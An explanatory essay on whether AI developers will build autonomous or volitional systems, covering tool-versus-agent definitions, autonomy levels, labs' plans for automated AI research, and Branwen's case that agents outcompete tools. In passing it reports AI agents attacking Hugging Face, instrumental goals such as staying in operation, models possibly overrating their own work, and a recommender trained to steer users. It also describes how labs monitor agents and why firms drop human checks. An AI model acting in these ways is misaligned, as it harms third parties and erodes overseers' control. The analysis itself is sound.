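# Will developers build autonomous or volitional AI, and could AI remain only a tool?

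## What "tool", "agent", "autonomous" and "volitional" mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how much they do without a person. Some answer a question and stop, while others browse websites, write and run programs or place orders, and report back when they finish. People have argued for years about which kind the most capable future systems will be. Some expect advanced AI to remain a tool, a system that produces answers, predictions or plans and leaves a person to decide and act. Others expect developers to build agents, systems that choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal and adjust to what happens.

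Writers on both sides tend to mix three claims: that developers will build highly autonomous systems, that those systems will have aims nobody gave them, and that a world without them is possible. Someone can accept one of these claims without accepting the others. For example, they may expect autonomous systems everywhere but doubt that any will have aims of its own, or they may think a world of tools is quite possible but expect developers not to choose it.

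Computer scientists have used "agent" since the 1970s, but *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds that the word still has no standard definition. The paper quotes OpenAI, which emphasizes delegation and describes its agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic, which emphasizes who controls the steps and describes systems in which a language model directs its own process and its own use of software tools. Users are confused too. The paper cites work by Shome and colleagues in which people held back from giving an agent instructions because they could not tell how far it would go.

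### Display or execute

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) offers a usable distinction between tools and agents. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophe from AI. The institute pictured advanced AI as a machine that tries to maximise a utility function, which is a score for states of the world. Karnofsky objected that this picture assumed the AI would be an agent.

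His example was Google Maps, which scores several routes by such things as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The program is not designed to maximise any single quantity in the world, so tricking the driver into accepting its suggestion would serve no purpose.

Karnofsky then described the difference with two short sets of instructions that begin the same way. Both kinds of system use a data set D to calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P. A tool then summarises that calculation for the user, reporting what A is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions would also score well on P. An agent instead executes A. He calls it "a category error" to say that the tool version "wants" something. Many programs can run either way. Watson, the IBM program that played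 the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, spoke its answers on television, but it could just as easily have listed its top candidates with a score beside each.

From this he predicted that tools should be "our default picture" of how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as broadly capable as people, will work. His main reason was that practically all software up to then could run as a tool and usually did. He also suspected, without high confidence, that intelligence always involves listing and scoring possible actions before carrying any of them out, so a programmer can leave out the last step. Large companies now sell agents, so his claim that software usually runs as a tool has held up less well than his claim that it can.

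Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, preferred to call such systems "non-self-modifying planning Oracles", an oracle being an AI that only answers questions. Karnofsky, however, had tried to distinguish his tools from the oracles that the institute discussed, which he took to be goal-driven machines locked in a box. Gwern Branwen later argued, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that agents would outcompete tools. Karnofsky had once guessed that the tool-agent distinction might explain why so few experts worried about AI. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) reports that as he got to know the field, he stopped believing that experts had such strong reasons for their lack of worry. This change doesn't affect his definition of a tool.

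Judging how well the scheme fits today's systems requires understanding reinforcement learning and scaffolds. Reinforcement learning is a kind of training in which a system observes its surroundings, acts and receives a numerical reward. An algorithm adjusts the system to repeat actions that score well, so over many rounds it comes to act in ways that bring in more total reward. A scaffold is ordinary software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and act repeatedly. A language model on its own only produces text. The scaffold reads the text, runs any command in it, returns the result to the model and prompts it for the next step, repeating this until the task is done.

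In a system of this kind, the step that separates tool from agent is largely in the scaffold. If the scaffold shows the proposed command to a person, the system works as a tool; if it runs the command, the system works as an agent. Karnofsky was therefore right that developers can separate the two, but turning one into the other takes little work. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) makes the related point that the same model can have a very different profile depending on its scaffold and environment. The calculating step fits Karnofsky's description less well. In a trained neural network, no programmer has written down P and there is no table of scored options for the user to inspect, so a tool built on one does not automatically have the transparency he expected.

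### Autonomy as a scale

Autonomy is how much a system does without human approval, so it comes in degrees. Karnofsky's own account already allowed for this. He accepted that a tool might recommend collecting more data, and that once people had seen certain recommendations work out, they could stop reviewing each one, which would gradually make the system less of a pure tool.

Engineers have graded autonomy for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea machines to the levels of driving automation. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose five levels for AI agents and name each after the user's remaining role.

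| Level | The user's role | A travel system at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Lists routes on request; the person chooses and books |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts an itinerary that the person edits, and searches for flights while the person looks at hotels |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans the whole trip, stopping to ask about budget and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | Books the trip when told to, stopping only for a password or a sign-off on payment |
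| 5 | Observer | Keeps rearranging the person's travel unasked; the person can read the log or switch the system off |

A product's name does not always indicate its level. Feng and colleagues put Microsoft's Copilot at the first level and OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent from early 2025, only at the second. Neighbouring levels can also carry similar risks. They note that an agent that can earn money by itself once a user clicks "approve" is about as risky as one that never asks. A travel system that sends forty approval requests a day to someone who accepts them all is formally at level 4, but in practice it works much like a system that never asks.

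An agent can be highly autonomous without being very capable. Feng and colleagues describe an agent whose only tool is a calculator but which runs all day in the background without supervision, and a far more powerful agent that checks with its user before acting. They argue that developers choose the level of autonomy and could choose a low one for a very strong system. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) applies this distinction in a governance scheme with two ratings, one for what an agent is technically able to do and one for how much its operators allow. The capability rating informs the permission rating but does not determine it.

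Autonomy and competence are harder to measure separately than to define separately. Feng and colleagues suggest running an agent on test tasks without help, then adding human involvement round by round until it passes a set threshold. The least involvement it needs to pass determines its autonomy level. This test measures competence along with autonomy, because a clumsy agent would fail the unaided round and get a low level even if its developer lets it run unsupervised.

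Another dimension is generality, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define as the range of tasks and domains a system can handle. A driverless taxi is highly autonomous but only drives, while a chatbot can discuss both tax law and beekeeping but takes no action in either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also rate efficacy, a system's power to change its surroundings. A tool that only gives advice can have considerable efficacy if people follow the advice. In their matrix, a system with comprehensive influence that works entirely through human intermediaries gets the same rating as one with intermediate influence that acts directly on the physical world.

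### Three readings of "volitional"

"Volitional" is the least settled of the four words, and an exchange on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, illustrates this. *Poorly-Aimed Death Rays* compares a superintelligent AI to a beam weapon strong enough to destroy a planet. The post argues that with that much power, a small error of aim kills everyone, whether or not anything meant harm, so it is a mistake to rely on a "volitionless tool" for safety.

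One commenter disagreed, arguing that an AGI without volition would be "incomparably safer" and very unlikely to cause human extinction, and that people could proceed slowly with it, building in stopping points and modelling its outputs beforehand. Another commenter argued that an AI has volition as soon as somebody gives it a command, because it is then optimising some output that affects the world. A third cited mortality statistics for 1990 to 2019, according to which at least 97% of deaths did not result from anyone's volition, and added that we have no "gears-level model" (a working account of the mechanism) for deciding whether an artificial system has volition.

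The statistics are weak evidence against the claim they were meant to answer, because that claim was about extinction and the statistics record how individuals died in a world where no machine had plans of its own. The remark about the missing model is better, and helps explain why the other two talked past each other. The word has at least three meanings, and an observer would test for each one differently.

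In the loosest sense, a system is volitional if it pursues a goal that someone gave it. The commenter who found volition in every command seems to have meant this. An observer can test for it by blocking the system's usual path to the goal to see whether it finds another, then withdrawing the command to see whether it stops. A chess program passes this test, and so does any real agent, so calling an agent volitional in this sense adds nothing.

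On a stricter reading, the system must keep goals across tasks without anyone asking it to. To test this, an observer ends one task, assigns an unrelated one, and looks for traces of the old goal in the new work. Scaffolds complicate the result because they store notes. If deleting the notes removes the old goal, the goal was stored in a text file. Whether that should count is partly a matter of taste, but the effect on a person whose bookings keep changing is the same either way.

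The strongest reading requires a system to have aims that nobody gave it. Definitions already differed on this in the 1990s. Among those that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collect, Franklin and Graesser wrote in 1997 of an agent pursuing "its own agenda", while Wooldridge wrote in 1999 of computer systems acting to meet their design objectives. To test for an aim that nobody gave, an observer would have to list everything that users and developers asked for and everything that training rewarded, which nobody can do for a large model, and then find the system working towards something the list doesn't explain.

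Goals that derive from other goals make the test even less clear. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) reserves the word "agent" for systems that develop goals beyond those they start with. Its example is a capuchin monkey that learns from its peers to crack things open with a stone for food, then starts cracking every object it finds. The cracking is a new goal, but it derives from hunger. In AI, goals that a system pursues because they help with almost any other goal, such as getting resources or staying in operation, are called instrumental goals. They could look like aims that nobody gave the system.

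Two experiments bear on whether an AI agent can be volitional, but neither settles it. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) ran agents built on large language models (LLMs) in a continuous loop, with lasting memory and no task. Each agent did one of three things: build projects, investigate its own workings, or philosophise. The paper attributes these patterns mainly to training data and architecture. That caution seems right, because a system that must produce output at every turn will produce something whether or not it has volition. Stronger evidence would be an agent that kept to its project even when it had to give something up to do so. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) started from the view that an LLM agent working on an assigned task is still only a tool, and had an agent generate its own tasks instead. The agent determined the content of each task, but the researchers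 had built it to set itself tasks.

Suppose the travel system at level 5 changes a flight overnight without asking. Its owner may have told it months ago to keep every trip as cheap as possible, in which case it is following a standing order with a great deal of autonomy. It may have been told to save money on one trip and applied that goal to all later ones. Or it may be steering the owner's travel towards something that neither the owner nor the developer specified. The changed ticket looks the same in all three cases, so an observer can tell them apart only by knowing the history of the system's instructions and training.

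The term "volitional AI" is useful only if it means a system with lasting aims of its own that it pursues without being asked, which is more than autonomy requires. At a minimum, the system would have to keep a goal after the task it belonged to had ended. The clearest case would be a system with an aim that nobody gave it. Whether such a system would be conscious is a separate question.

### How strong a tool-only future

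The claim that AI could remain a tool also comes in several strengths, and a fact that refutes one may leave the others untouched.

The most demanding version of keeping AI only a tool is a world with no AI agents at all, but companies have already released them. By mid-2025, Feng and colleagues could cite Operator, the software-engineering agent Devin and Google's Deep Research as released products, and both OpenAI and Anthropic describe what they offer as agents. Anyone who still wants a world without agents is proposing to withdraw existing ones, which is different from not building them, and harder.

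A more moderate version rules out only systems that are highly capable, general and highly autonomous all at once. It allows driverless taxis, because they are narrow. It also allows a highly capable general adviser that never acts, or a general assistant that acts freely but is not very good. This is the usual sense of "tool-only future". Its weak point is the word "highly", since someone has to set the thresholds, and existing products may not be far below them. *Separating Capability from Permission* places advanced coding agents on the fourth of its five capability levels and likens agents at that level to senior operators. If coding agents also count as general, whether they stay permitted depends mostly on how much their users let them do alone.

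The weakest version accepts even highly capable autonomous agents, provided they are few and contained and other AI systems remain tools. Feng and colleagues say careful work on fully autonomous agents may be justified in a closed environment where their actions can't affect the outside world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are stricter, and consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are significantly limited, and it is robustly aligned, meaning it reliably does what people intend. An agent that trades in a simulated market could meet the containment condition, but would no longer meet it if connected to a brokerage account.

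## What organisations say they are building

Most companies building the strongest AI systems want those systems to act more autonomously. By 2026, several had singled out AI research as work they wanted AI to take over. If AI systems did the research needed to build better AI systems, and those systems then did the same, the result would be recursive self-improvement (RSI).

Companies mean different things by AI that improves itself. Some count any contribution that AI makes to improving models, while others mean AI doing the whole job without people, according to *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press article from September 2026 in the Los Angeles Times. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in the article that the first kind has been going on for years, because developers use one generation of models to write code for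 the next.

The table below sets out what organisations commit to in nine statements. OpenAI's statements come from its 2018 Charter and from *Research acceleration* (2026), a post about how its researchers use AI. Anthropic states its mission on its website and describes automated research in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* covers the launch of Recursive Superintelligence, and the Los Angeles Times quotes Elon Musk of xAI and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI.

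| Organisation and date | Aim | Autonomy sought | Role kept for people | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | High, by definition | Not part of the definition | Must benefit all of humanity |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | "an automated AI researcher that can work under human supervision", by March 2028 | Carries out research projects | Setting priorities, judging results, deciding what to scale, pause or deploy | Human control preserved; "informed democratic choices" |
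| Anthropic, September 2026 | "to ensure that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI" | No target; publishes how much research its AI leads | Supervision | Would slow or pause if competitors verifiably did too |
| Google DeepMind, standing mission | "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" | Unspecified | Unspecified | "Responsibly" |
| Meta, July 2025 | "to bring personal superintelligence to everyone" | Enough to help each user with their own goals | Users choose the goals | Care over safety and over which models to publish |
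| xAI (Musk), March 2026 | "every successive model is built by the one before it" | Full automation of model improvement, by 2027 at the latest | Shrinking | None given with the forecast |
| Recursive Superintelligence, May 2026 | "AI that recursively improves itself" | The whole research cycle | None named at launch | None named at launch |
| Alibaba, September 2025 | Superintelligence that improves itself and surpasses people | Rises in stages | People receive help in the middle stage | None built into the stages |
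| Microsoft AI, 2025 | "humanist superintelligence" | Expressly not high | AI stays in the service of people | "carefully calibrated, contextualized, within limits" |

### From general intelligence to automated research

OpenAI's Charter makes autonomy part of its definition of AGI, so an adviser that outperformed every human expert but never acted would not count. The definition also concerns work that people pay for, so a system could meet it without wanting anything beyond its assignments.

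The company's September 2026 target is narrower. OpenAI wrote that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that completes clearly specified pieces of research under human direction. Some of these would take a skilled researcher a few days. The next step is an automated researcher. On the same day, the software developer Willison (2026) joked on his blog that recursive self-improvement (RSI) was OpenAI's "new AGI". There is some truth in this, since the company now reports its progress by how much research its systems do.

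OpenAI said that the benefits of automated research do not make rapid recursive self-improvement (RSI) "necessarily an outcome we should pursue", and that it does not yet know how to reach full, aligned RSI safely. It argues for continuing partly because an automated AI researcher could also work on alignment. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay at the same time saying he hoped the industry would slow down.

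Anthropic has given no date for an automated researcher. Its mission concerns an AI transition that it expects to happen whether or not it takes part, and it says the public needs its measurements to understand that transition. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, is unpersuaded. He told the Associated Press that automating AI research was probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity", because the process speeds up as AI does more of it.

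Musk was less guarded in March 2026, when he said that on xAI's Grok models "humans are gradually getting less and less in the loop". He said the process was not yet fully automated, but might be by the end of the year and would be no later than 2027. Musk has a long record of missing his own predicted dates, so his forecast is better evidence of what he wants than of when it will happen.

Recursive Superintelligence exists solely to automate the scientific method completely, starting with AI research and then moving to other sciences. Its founders include Richard Socher, formerly of Salesforce, and Tim Rocktäschel, formerly of Google DeepMind. Rocktäschel draws on the novelist Stanisław Lem, who described a point at which knowledge grows too fast for people to absorb. On this reasoning, keeping people involved in the research would slow it down. The company raised $650 million at a valuation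 of $4.65 billion from investors including GV (Google's venture arm) and the chipmaker Nvidia.

Alibaba, a Chinese company, has the same ambition as the American developers. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual cloud conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point. He described three stages, in which AI first learns from people, then acts in the world to assist them, and finally improves itself and surpasses them. He placed agents in the second stage.

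Google DeepMind's mission is broad enough to suit a company that makes only tools, so its leaders' remarks are more informative. Demis Hassabis, who runs it, predicted in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was a few years away. *2027*, a post by the pseudonymous blogger therandomarchivist, quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin as saying on 14 October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill", with researchers and models creating the next models together. The post also reports that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors two weeks later that AI was already speeding up training and releases. If these reports are accurate, Google is pursuing much the same thing as OpenAI, though neither Brin nor Pichai described a process without researchers.

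In a July 2025 letter titled *Personal Superintelligence*, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta aims to build AI that helps people pursue their own goals. He contrasted this with others in the industry who, he wrote, want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work. An AI that helps people pursue their own goals could be a tool, but it could also be an agent that carries out tasks all day. Zuckerberg also reported early signs of Meta's systems improving themselves.

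Microsoft comes closest to endorsing a tool-only future. Suleyman wrote in 2025 that humanist superintelligence would not be "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy". Like a tool-only future, this would rule out a system that combines high capability, generality and high autonomy. But Suleyman did not say how much autonomy is too much, and Microsoft sells agents as well as advisers. It is also a major shareholder in OpenAI, so it stands to profit if OpenAI builds an automated researcher.

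### How far practice has followed

According to OpenAI's own figures, the total running time of agents in its research organisation was below the researchers' own working time before June 2026. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI output a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000.

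Running time measures effort, and an agent can run for eight hours and produce nothing useful. OpenAI also looked at what researchers delegate. It sorted the agents' output into phases of research, from deciding what to study to communicating results, using a classification by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Every phase had grown since January, when writing code was the largest. Help with technical problems and the monitoring of training runs had grown notably, while high-level planning remained a minimal fraction. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed a researcher to step in at least once.

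So "intern" is a fair name. The system does assigned work, needs help with the longer assignments and rarely plans the research.

Anthropic tries to capture the same change in one figure, its R&D Automation Index. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the upper levels. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would identify a problem, plan a response, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement.

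In February 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development. By August it led 26%, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Anthropic found no area at AL5. "Led" therefore describes how Claude carries out an assignment someone has given it, and doesn't mean that Claude decided what the company should research.

The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic arrived at its 26% figure. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other internal documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and separate copies of Claude rated the level of automation.

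Anthropic's model rated its own share of the work. It might have overrated its contribution or accepted confident claims in a work log at face value. The direction of the trend is therefore more trustworthy than its size. Comparing February with August removes some of this problem if the raters made the same errors in both months, but the jump could still exaggerate the change. Over 90% of the work was already at AL3 or higher, so a modest improvement, or a slightly looser reading of "most of a task", could move many tasks into AL4 at once.

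The word "supervises" can also mislead at this scale, because for most individual actions the only check comes from software. About 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Software checks each action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions that month. A second system scans the logs afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. Staff who assign tasks presumably look at the results.

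METR, an outside nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 examining whether all this produces faster progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff studied test scores for released and unreleased models, data on computing and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace.

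The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

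Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

According to the published part, users of Anthropic's best internal model reported in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. People may overrate their own gains, and work that AI does quickly still has to wait for work that it does slowly or for computers to run experiments. Employees' estimates of their own productivity are therefore a poor measure of how close a laboratory is to running itself.

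METR found that people remained in control and that most of the acceleration came from using AI as an assistant, but it also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted many of its conclusions. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he cited METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

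The wider industry is harder to assess. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME on 14 October, covers a report on how companies that warn of self-improving AI are working to build it. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore et al., 2026), published the same month by the research organisation RAND, sets out what companies have made public. Several leading laboratories say AI writes most of their new code, but no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. The public record is incomplete, because laboratories do not systematically report how much of their research AI does or how many improvements began as an AI system's idea.

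### People who want AI with aims of its own

No organisation in the table says it wants AI to pursue aims nobody gave it. Some individuals, including a few eminent ones, welcome that prospect.

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would be humanity's descendants and would eventually take over from it. Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning and shared the Turing Award, made a similar case in his 2023 talk *AI Succession*. He has since argued that humanity has no common government that could stop this, that researchers will work out how intelligence works and go beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain power over time. He thinks people should prepare for this succession rather than resist it.

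Even if Sutton's prediction is right, it doesn't follow that people should help bring it about. People can foresee something and still work hard to delay it. His claim that power flows to the most intelligent is also open to doubt, since clever people often work for less clever ones.

The effective accelerationism movement, or e/acc, spread similar ideas online. Its 2022 founding notes, which the physicist Guillaume Verdon co-wrote under a pseudonym, state that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Many who later added "e/acc" to their social media profiles, including prominent investors, mostly meant that they favoured rapid technological growth, and not all of them supported replacing humanity.

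Daniel Faggella, a writer and event organiser, is more explicit. He wants AI developers to aim for a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future. His 2025 gathering on the subject in San Francisco drew about a hundred guests, some from AI companies. His following is small beside the companies in the table, and neither he nor Verdon runs a company that trains leading models. Larry Page, Google's other co-founder, has reportedly expressed a similar view. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recalls a conversation in which Page defended digital life as a natural and desirable next step in evolution, though Google never adopted this as a goal.

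Firms that talk about building beings are also few, and some later stop. Altera, a start-up founded by the neuroscientist Robert Yang, set out to make digital humans and raised about $9 million in 2024. It placed its agents in simulated societies in the video game *Minecraft*. By 2025 it had renamed itself Fundamental Research Labs and was selling an agent that works on spreadsheets. Suleyman told a TED audience in 2024 that people should think of AI as something like "a new digital species". The following year he published an essay titled *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*.

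Anthropic is a harder case than any of these. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 describes the character it wants the model to have, and the company hopes Claude will hold those values as its own. If training instils values such as honesty or concern for others, they would persist across tasks without anyone asking for them. However, Anthropic chose these values, and the constitution gives very high priority to not undermining human oversight. It describes a model with a lasting character, which is different from a model with projects of its own.

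### What stated aims are worth as evidence

A company has reasons to announce bold aims whether or not it can achieve them. Recursive Superintelligence was valued at $4.65 billion before it had published any technical results, so its investors were paying for its plan and its people. Researchers who want to work on the most advanced systems may also join whichever company claims to be closest to building them. Anthropic published its figures and invited METR in as it prepared to go public, when evidence of rapid progress could be very valuable.

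Despite these incentives, some evidence suggests that the talk of self-improvement is not mostly marketing. In its August risk report, Anthropic denied that its models had reached a threshold it had set. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the threshold as the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one, and by which Anthropic plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A company that only wanted to impress investors would have gladly announced that its models had crossed it. However, crossing the threshold brings obligations, which also give a company a motive to find that its models haven't.

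Staff who leave have different incentives, though they may also have strong opinions. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years researching how to train AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), he accuses the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". His account supports the view that insiders take the goal seriously, but it can't establish that they will reach it.

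The conditions OpenAI attached to its aim have changed what it does at least once. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August, it restricted work on its Astra model because early evidence suggested the model might have critical cyber capabilities. The following week, computing power for reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%, but work on other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the fall, so the total barely changed. OpenAI's other condition, "informed democratic choices", is much harder to apply because the company did not say who would make the choices or what result would stop it.

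Organisations' aims also change, as Altera's did, and so does their vocabulary. OpenAI's Charter refers to "highly autonomous systems", while its 2026 post describes a researcher working "under human supervision". The company may have become more cautious, or it may be describing an earlier stage towards the same goal. The wording alone doesn't show which, and neither phrase is good evidence of a fixed design.

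The companies' spending is firmer evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reorganised their own research around agents, and OpenAI has set a target date for a system that does more of that research. Developers will therefore probably keep trying to build highly autonomous systems. This is much weaker evidence that they will build volitional ones, because "autonomous" in these plans usually means carrying out an assignment without step-by-step supervision. Such a system is volitional in the loosest sense, which covers anything that pursues a goal someone gave it.

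Full automation of research would come closer to volition in the stricter sense, in which a system keeps goals across tasks without being asked. An AI system that did research for months would need to remember what it was trying to find out, drop failed experiments and choose new ones. At AL5 it would also identify the problems to work on. But if it chose every problem because its developers had told it to build better models, its long-term aim would still be theirs. The major developers' plans therefore fit the loosest sense of volition and, if they succeed, may require something like the stricter one. Only the advocates of succession openly welcome AI with aims that nobody gave it.

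## Why autonomous systems tend to outcompete tools

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons to expect agents to outcompete tools, even if many developers would rather build tools. The economic reason is that waiting for a person to approve each action slows a system down, so anyone who removes that step gains an advantage over competitors. The other reason is that systems should learn better when they can choose what to examine, compute and try, so agents would beat tools even at giving advice.

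If only the economic reason holds, people who accept slower work can keep their tools and get equally good advice. If only the learning reason holds, people can let a system search and experiment freely and still make the final decision themselves.

### Approval as the slowest step

The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering for how much faster a process gets when only part of it speeds up. Suppose human work takes up a share h of a task's time, and everything else becomes s times faster. The task then takes h + (1 − h)/s of its original time. The human work takes as long as before, however large s becomes, so the whole task can speed up by a factor of at most 1/h.

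Branwen applies this to high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounted for half the delay in each decision, no improvement to the program could make the firm more than twice as fast.

Suppose a task takes 50 minutes of AI work and 10 minutes of human checking. Faster AI can speed up the task at most sixfold, because the check still takes 10 minutes. If the AI becomes ten times faster, its part takes 5 minutes and the whole task takes 15, a fourfold gain. Dropping the check would have saved a sixth of the total time when the AI was slow, but now it would save two thirds.

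This applies most directly where each step has to wait for the one before, as in trading or driving. In other work, the AI can start the next task while a person checks the last one. In the example, the AI would then finish twelve tasks an hour and one person could check six, so a firm could have every task checked by employing two people. The cost of reviewers would then be more of a problem for the firm than the delay, and it could weigh that cost against the cost of mistakes.

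A firm should therefore drop the check when the time saved is worth more than the added chance of an error multiplied by the cost of that error. Suppose the check takes ten minutes of a reviewer's time, worth $15, and reduces the chance of a $1,000 mistake from 3% to 1%. Dropping it would save $15 but add $20 in expected losses, so the firm should keep it. Now suppose a better model makes the same mistake only 1% of the time without the check and 0.5% with it. Dropping the check would then add only $5 in expected losses, so the firm should drop it. But if the mistake would cost $1 million, dropping the check would add $5,000 in expected losses, so the firm should keep it.

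Better AI therefore makes checks less attractive, because they catch fewer mistakes and the AI could get more done in any time it spends waiting for them. During a ten-minute check by a person, the fast AI could do two more tasks, compared with a fifth of a task for the slow one.

Eventually a human check may even add mistakes. Branwen's essay describes how this happened in advanced chess, where people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, even players below grandmaster level were contributing a lot by choosing among moves that programs suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes decided more and more games, some as trivial as a mouse slip, and people now mostly prepare openings. This change was unusually easy to detect in chess, because everyone agrees on who won and players can compare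 thousands of games with and without human help. A hospital would take much longer to learn whether its doctors' checks still improved on a program's decisions.

People who mostly approve a machine's choices also lose skill, as drivers do when they always follow satellite navigation. A firm may notice that its reviewers rarely catch errors and conclude that it doesn't need them, even though they would have caught more if they had stayed in practice.

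Branwen adds that customers want results rather than advice. Someone who asks for directions usually wants to arrive, and would happily not drive at all. This argument is persuasive for errands but less so for decisions that people value making themselves, such as where to live or whether to have an operation. The essay also concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters or of many systems failing at once could slow or stop the adoption of agents. It claims that the economic pressure towards agents will always exist, but a society could still resist it.

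### Acting as a way to learn

Branwen uses "action" broadly. The term covers a neural network's choices about which parts of an input to focus on, how long to compute before answering, which examples to train on and how to adjust its own design. It also covers consulting a database and running experiments in the outside world. These actions all help because most data and computation add little to what a system already has, so a system that can pick the informative parts learns more from the same effort.

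Suppose a system has to find the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a material fails. If it learns from tests at random temperatures, it will need on the order of a thousand to find that temperature to within a degree. If it can choose its tests, it can start at 500 degrees, move to 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keep halving the range, so ten tests are enough. In toy problems like this, the number of random examples needed to reduce the error to ε grows in proportion to 1/ε, while the number of well-chosen examples grows only with log(1/ε). Real problems are rarely this neat, and for ordinary experiments the essay cites possible gains of 50% or more over simple designs.

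Acting helps even more when success is rare. A data set of random robot-arm movements would probably not include a single successful grip, so a system that only studied the data would have no success to learn from. A system that controls the arm can repeat the attempts that came closest and improve on them. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, started by learning to predict the moves in human games. It then played against itself and reached positions that the human games did not include, which took it from professional to superhuman strength.

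The essay's commercial example is YouTube, which moved from predicting the next video a person would watch to choosing recommendations by reinforcement learning, to account for their later effects. The work's lead author called it YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and said that it could "lead the users toward a different state". Viewers still pick each video, so the product looks like a tool, but its training rewards it for changing what viewers do later. Branwen has similar doubts about Google Maps, Karnofsky's model of a tool. Google presumably tests variations on its users and keeps those that increase traffic, so the program and the company's testing together may behave more like an agent than the program alone.

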